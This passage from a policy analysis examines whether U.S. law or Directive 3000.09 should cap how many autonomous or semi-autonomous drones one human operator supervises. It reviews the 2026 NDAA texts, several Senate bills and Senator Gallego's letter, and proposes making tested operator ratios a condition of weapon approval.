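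### Whether human systems integration already does the work of a floor

Supporters of the present system can argue that a number in Directive 3000.09 would duplicate better work done elsewhere. Human systems integration deals with each weapon separately, so it can produce a number without the drawbacks of a universal one. It starts before the weapon exists, when a second console or a clearer display is still cheap to add. It also covers semi-autonomous drones, which the senior review does not. If the analysis shows that an operator can safely supervise eight drones, the service can put that number in the requirement, test the system at that ratio, write it into the tactics and create enough posts. Under paragraph 2.12.a of the directive, commanders would then have to use the drones in a way consistent with the tactics and the testing.

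Existing rules allow each step in that sequence, and a careful service might take them all. But each step is optional, and the people who decide whether to take it also have to control costs. The department's stated goal for human systems integration is to optimize "total system performance and total ownership costs". People are a large part of what a weapon costs to own, so an analyst who finds a way to remove operators advances the cost half of that goal. A staffing floor is meant to stop such cuts once the crew is down to a certain size.

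The acquisition reforms make such trades easier. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 lets officials in charge of a portfolio of programs move money and "quickly adjust system features" to stay on time and within budget. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems in July 2026. A manager with these powers could quickly pay for a better warning display when trials show that operators are overloaded, but could also drop the display to meet a deadline and leave the planned ratio unchanged.

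The smallest crew is not always the cheapest. From 2003 to 2012, the Navy reduced crews on many of its ships under a policy it called "optimal manning". GAO reported in 2017 that the ships' total operating and support costs and maintenance backlogs had grown during those years, and Navy officials said the cuts had harmed readiness. The Navy later restored some of the crew. A full estimate of a drone's cost might similarly show that extra operators save at least as much as they cost, for example by losing fewer drones.

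Ships also gave the Navy evidence that budget officials could use, since rust and broken pumps appear in repair bills. If an operator approves twenty strikes without proper thought, the service's accounts may show no added expense. The harm may fall on civilians or appear only after a long investigation, and ordinary estimates of ownership costs include neither. Human systems integration can still identify the danger, but the finding will limit a program only if an official with authority over the requirement, the tactics or the money makes it binding.

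## Who can change the directive, and whether Congress would add a staffing rule

The deputy secretary of defense could limit the number of drones per operator, or drop the requirement for human judgment, by signing a new version of Directive 3000.09. Deputy secretaries approved both versions so far without a vote in Congress. Because the directive is an internal order, the department doesn't have to publish a draft or invite public comment.

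Congress requires only that the secretary of defense notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days after modifying the directive, under section 251 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024. The committees could then hold a hearing or draft legislation, but the new text would already be in force.

### The order for a new version

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for yearly reviews of it. No new version had become public by 2 December, when Vincent reported on the department's plans for autonomous forces without mentioning the directive. This is weak evidence that the department missed the deadline, because it may have issued a text that it has not released, though it would still have had to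 notify the defense committees.

The memorandum sets no crew number, and it could support either more or fewer drones per operator. It directs agencies to speed up the adoption of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wanted to move quickly could describe a staffing minimum as such a barrier. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed. A service that wanted fewer drones per operator could argue that nobody can monitor twenty at once. However, this definition is an outcome standard, like the directive's definition of operator supervision, and it lacks even the directive's loose deadline of acting before the damage becomes unacceptable.

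The memorandum could affect crews in two less direct ways. It ordered the secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national security AI. Those methods could include trials of overloaded operators, though the memorandum doesn't mention such trials. It also requires agencies to bring their other policies into line with it and review them annually. Those policies probably include some of the instructions on testing and acquisition that shape crew plans.

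A yearly review makes the directive less durable. The department left the 2012 text almost unchanged for ten years, but officials will now have a regular chance to add a staffing rule or weaken the clauses that imply one. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. Changing only the definitions could affect which drones need senior review without changing how many drones one person may supervise.

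### Senator Gallego's questions

On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the planned revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would offset the risks of any change that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over force. He requested answers to six questions by 26 June:

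1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from AI targeting recommendations?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries could use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its foreign bases or overflight rights?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy will manipulate the weapons?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
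5. Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how often?
6. Who is working on civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have dedicated staff for it?

None of the senator's questions is about how many weapons one operator may supervise. The sixth is about staff, but only analysts who study civilian harm, and a unit could have many of them and still assign twenty drones to each operator. The department could have mentioned crew ratios in its answer to the first question, since an operator with time to check a target is one protection against friendly fire. But a letter from one senator can't compel the department to answer or to change the directive.

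### The Senate's defense bill

Congress has a better opportunity in the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy for the department. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal year 2027 version in June by a vote of 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes that version as a regulatory framework that largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

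The Senate committee's text would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so a deputy secretary alone could no longer remove the requirement. Where Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be "designed to allow" judgment, the text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. It would also require systems to be "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility".

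The word "employed" in the Senate text matters a great deal for the test case. The directive's main clause hardly affects a unit that moves from four drones per operator to twenty, because the unit has not redesigned anything. But the unit has changed how it employs the drones. Under the Senate text, someone could argue that the new practice breaks the law because operators are approving strikes by reflex. That argument would still need evidence about the operators, since the text doesn't define how much judgment is appropriate.

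According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require systems to allow supervision, include ways to intervene, provide adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they select targets. It would write the directive's senior review into law and set up a repository for failures and near misses. The central test office would have to ensure that weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions, although the administration's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The association's list includes no crew number, workload limit or duty to analyze workload.

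Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill essentially bans using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That standard is undefined, so the ban's strictness depends on the department's interpretation. The ban would permit a launch of twenty drones if the department decided that one human judgment at launch was enough for all of them.

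### Senator Kelly's provision

Much of this language comes from two bills. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 4 June. Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced the other bill on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into its draft.

Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency". This includes the ability to understand the weapon's operational context and to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force. An operator who has lost track of fifteen of his twenty drones is hardly informed about those fifteen, so the definition gives some basis for objecting to giving one operator twenty drones.

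The design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duties to allow supervision and intervention apply only "when appropriate given system design". If developers design a drone to hunt without supervision, supervision may not be appropriate for that design. The wording therefore lets developers decide, through their choice of design, whether they have to provide for an operator at all.

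The more useful provisions for crew numbers are further down in the bill:

- The test director would have to publish standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for "human-machine team performance".
- Operators could report concerns about a weapon's reliability or the adequacy of its interface without fear of reprisal.
- The incident repository would collect "human-machine interaction failures affecting command or operator control".
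- Records would have to include the operator's actions as well as the weapon's targeting data.

To measure how well a team of people and drones performs, testers have to decide how many of each to put in the trial. The benchmarks would probably produce figures on workload as a result, though the bill doesn't require testers to try several ratios or to set a maximum. The reporting channel would help too, because operators are likely to notice that they can't keep up before it shows in any statistics.

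Under the bill, the department could not field a weapon capable of attacking without human supervision until the test director certified that it allows ultimate human responsibility. The bill would require new tests after "any significant software update or change in operational environment". A change in the number of operators is neither, so the bill has the same gap as the directive's rules on retesting. Read literally, the certification requirement also would not cover supervised drones.

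If enacted, Sen. Kelly's amendment would stop the department from dropping the judgment requirement, but the secretary could still rewrite the directive and decide what level of judgment is appropriate. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) therefore overstates the amendment's effect in reporting that it would effectively override the president's order if it survived the legislative process. Kelly voted against the whole defense bill, mainly because of its cost and the administration's conduct over the war with Iran.

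### The House text and two other Senate bills

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the version prepared for a subcommittee in May, would instead require the secretary to revise the directive within a year of enactment. Section 1513 would leave most of the content to the department but require the new policy to cover certain topics, including "realistic and combat-effective requirements for operator intervention".

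The department could meet that instruction by setting a maximum number of drones per operator for each type of weapon, or by requiring a stop button. The word "combat-effective" could support either choice, since a commander may think an operator who often intervenes is slowing the attack, while a tester may think an operator who intervenes too late is ineffective.

The subcommittee's text would also have required the department to sort systems by factors that include "human involvement", and to set approval and oversight rules for each category. If the department treated one operator for four drones and one for twenty as different levels of involvement, it could put them in different categories. The secretary would have had to tell Congress twice a year through 2032 which systems and uses officials had approved, restricted or suspended. The word "restricted" suggests that an approval could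 carry limits, which could include a crew ratio.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closest to requiring a workload test. Under the bill, testing "may include" how operators respond, to ensure that they have "enough time to exercise judgment" and can reject a recommendation. A trial with one operator and twenty drones would show whether the operator has that time and ability. But "may" makes such a trial optional, while the next subsection uses "shall" to require other tests.

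Schiff's bill would also restore the 2012 rule that an unmanned weapon must not select new targets when it loses communications, and would extend that rule to autonomous weapons. But its list of changes that require a new senior review is nearly the same as the directive's and omits changes to the crew. The bill would make one "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and require that officer to exercise ultimate judgment. It defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. Such an officer may be responsible for hundreds of drones, so the rule would establish whom to blame without ensuring that the officer has time to think about each attack.

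Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require notice to the armed services committees at least 15 days before the first operational use of a category of high-consequence AI. The notice would have to identify "the accountable human decision-makers and operators". Lawmakers could work out the ratio of weapons to operators if the department gave them both figures. But the duty applies only to a category's first operational use, so it would not cover a unit that raised that ratio two years later.

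| Proposal | Most relevant words | Crew number or workload cap | Analysis of workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum | "ability to monitor" | No | Not required |
| Senate committee text | "ensure personnel exercise" judgment | None in the published account | None in the published account |
| Kelly's bill | "human-machine team performance" | No | Likely result of the benchmarks |
| House subcommittee text | "requirements for operator intervention" | Left to the department | Left to the department |
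| Schiff's bill | "enough time to exercise judgment" | None in its design, review and testing rules | Optional |
| Gillibrand's bill | "decision-makers and operators" | None in its approval and notice rules | Not required before approval |

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these provisions had become law by early December. The House committee reported its bill on 15 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and the Senate committee reported its own the same day. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that the Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to move toward debate on the bill, but the motion needed 60 votes. Senators tried again to take up the bill on 27 July. On 3 December, Congress was still deciding what to include in the annual defense bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter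 AI Chip Export Controls*, an article in The Washington Sun.

The two chambers have to agree on one text before the president can sign it, and negotiators often drop provisions that appear in only one version. Congress could combine the two approaches by putting the Senate's standard into law and ordering the department to write detailed rules under it. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw many parts of both bills as attempts by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's policy power. Their desire to do so could help a provision on human judgment survive, but none of these proposals sets a crew ratio.

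### The case for a number in law

Congress is not opposed to setting minimums for the military. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would raise the minimum number of amphibious warfare ships, bar staff cuts at the agencies that review service members' records, and order a review of whether the organization that launches military satellites has enough posts. Lawmakers could likewise set a minimum number of drone operators, bar cuts to their number, or order a review of whether there are enough.

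A numerical staffing rule is easy to check because an inspector can count the drones in the air and the people at the consoles without deciding what "appropriate" means. An operator who refuses a drone over the limit could cite the law, and the commander who assigned it could not claim that the standard was too vague to follow.

A legal limit would also affect budget decisions. Under a limit of four drones per operator, a service could still save money by cutting operators, but it would then have to ground some of its drones. Budget officials would see that effect at once, whereas now the service can keep those drones flying by assigning more to each operator, which hides the effect of the cut.

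### The case against

The first difficulty is that a numerical limit can quickly become wrong. In the queue model, an operator with four drones is busy 13% of the time. If new software cut the requests to a fifth of their current level, that share would fall below 3%. The limit would then waste trained people and might leave them too idle to stay alert.

The number can also become too weak. Suppose the enemy starts using decoys, and each drone now needs a decision every two minutes instead of every ten. An operator with four drones then receives 120 requests an hour, as many as an operator with twenty drones did before. The unit still complies with the law, even though its operator has the workload the law was supposed to prevent.

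Congress could revise a staffing ratio each year in the annual defense authorization act, but a weapon's software can change several times between acts. Since no single ratio suits every weapon, lawmakers could set separate ones, but to do so they would need test results that the Defense Department holds.

The services could also comply with a staffing rule without giving each drone more attention. A swarm of twenty drones might count as one weapon system, which would make the legal ratio 1:1. A unit could seat four more people at the consoles who were also answering radios or planning the next mission. Even attentive supervisors may add less protection than expected if their judgments aren't independent. If one operator misses 20% of the drones' mistakes and a second judges independently and does equally well, both miss only 4%. If they look at the same display and trust the same software,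 both could still miss nearly 20%, which was the danger with the Patriot crews in 2003.

The most serious problem with a staffing rule is that it could encourage the services to field weapons without supervisors. A limit of four drones per operator makes supervised drones more expensive but does not affect drones that nobody supervises after launch, so a service short of operators could ask for approval to field its drones without supervision. Congress could prevent this only by deciding which weapons must have a supervisor. The Senate committee has largely avoided that decision by adopting the department's flexible phrase.

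These objections are convincing against one ratio for every weapon, but weaker against a legal minimum for a particular class, such as drones that attack vehicles in towns. They also do not justify letting a service adopt an untested ratio.

### Making the tested ratio a condition of approval

A middle course would leave the number to the evidence but stop anyone from changing it quietly. It would work in five steps:

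1. The service states how many weapons each operator will supervise, and how often it expects each weapon to need a decision.
2. Testers try the weapon under those conditions, with planted mistakes, and record how many the operators catch in time.
3. The approval names the highest ratio and pace at which the operators passed.
4. A unit that wants to exceed either figure needs a new trial first.
5. In an emergency the commander may exceed them, but has to report it afterwards.

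How often the drones send requests matters as much as how many drones each operator handles. If testers passed the drones at 1:4, with each sending a request every ten minutes, the approval would allow each operator 24 requests an hour. Twenty drones would send 120 an hour at the same pace, and so would four drones if enemy decoys caused each to send one every two minutes. A limit on requests would cover both increases, while a limit on drones would cover only the first. For supervised drones that rarely send requests, the approval would need a different measure, such as how often the operator can look at each one.

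This approach answers the complaint that numbers become outdated, because a service with better software can run another trial and qualify for a higher ratio. It also fits the American position in Geneva that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and its use. It would need little new text. The department could add the operator-to-system ratio to the directive's list of changes that require a new review, and direct the reviewers to state the approved figure. The deputy secretary could do this in the overdue update without waiting for Congress.

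A rule in the directive requiring tests of staffing ratios could fail in several ways. A service could choose an easy trial, with few targets and no decoys, and get approval for a ratio that would fail in combat. Testing each ratio takes time, and the central test office has lost about half its civilian posts since May 2025. The rule would also last only until the next deputy secretary rewrote it, which could now happen every year. A short clause in the defense act requiring the department to test and record the ratio would be harder to remove and would not commit Congress to a number.

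The exemptions are the largest gap. Semi-autonomous drones don't need senior approval, so there is no approval to attach a condition to. The department could instead add the tested ratio to the written record of why a weapon is exempt, and require units to stay within that ratio. This would extend the rule to those drones without requiring three senior officials to approve each one.
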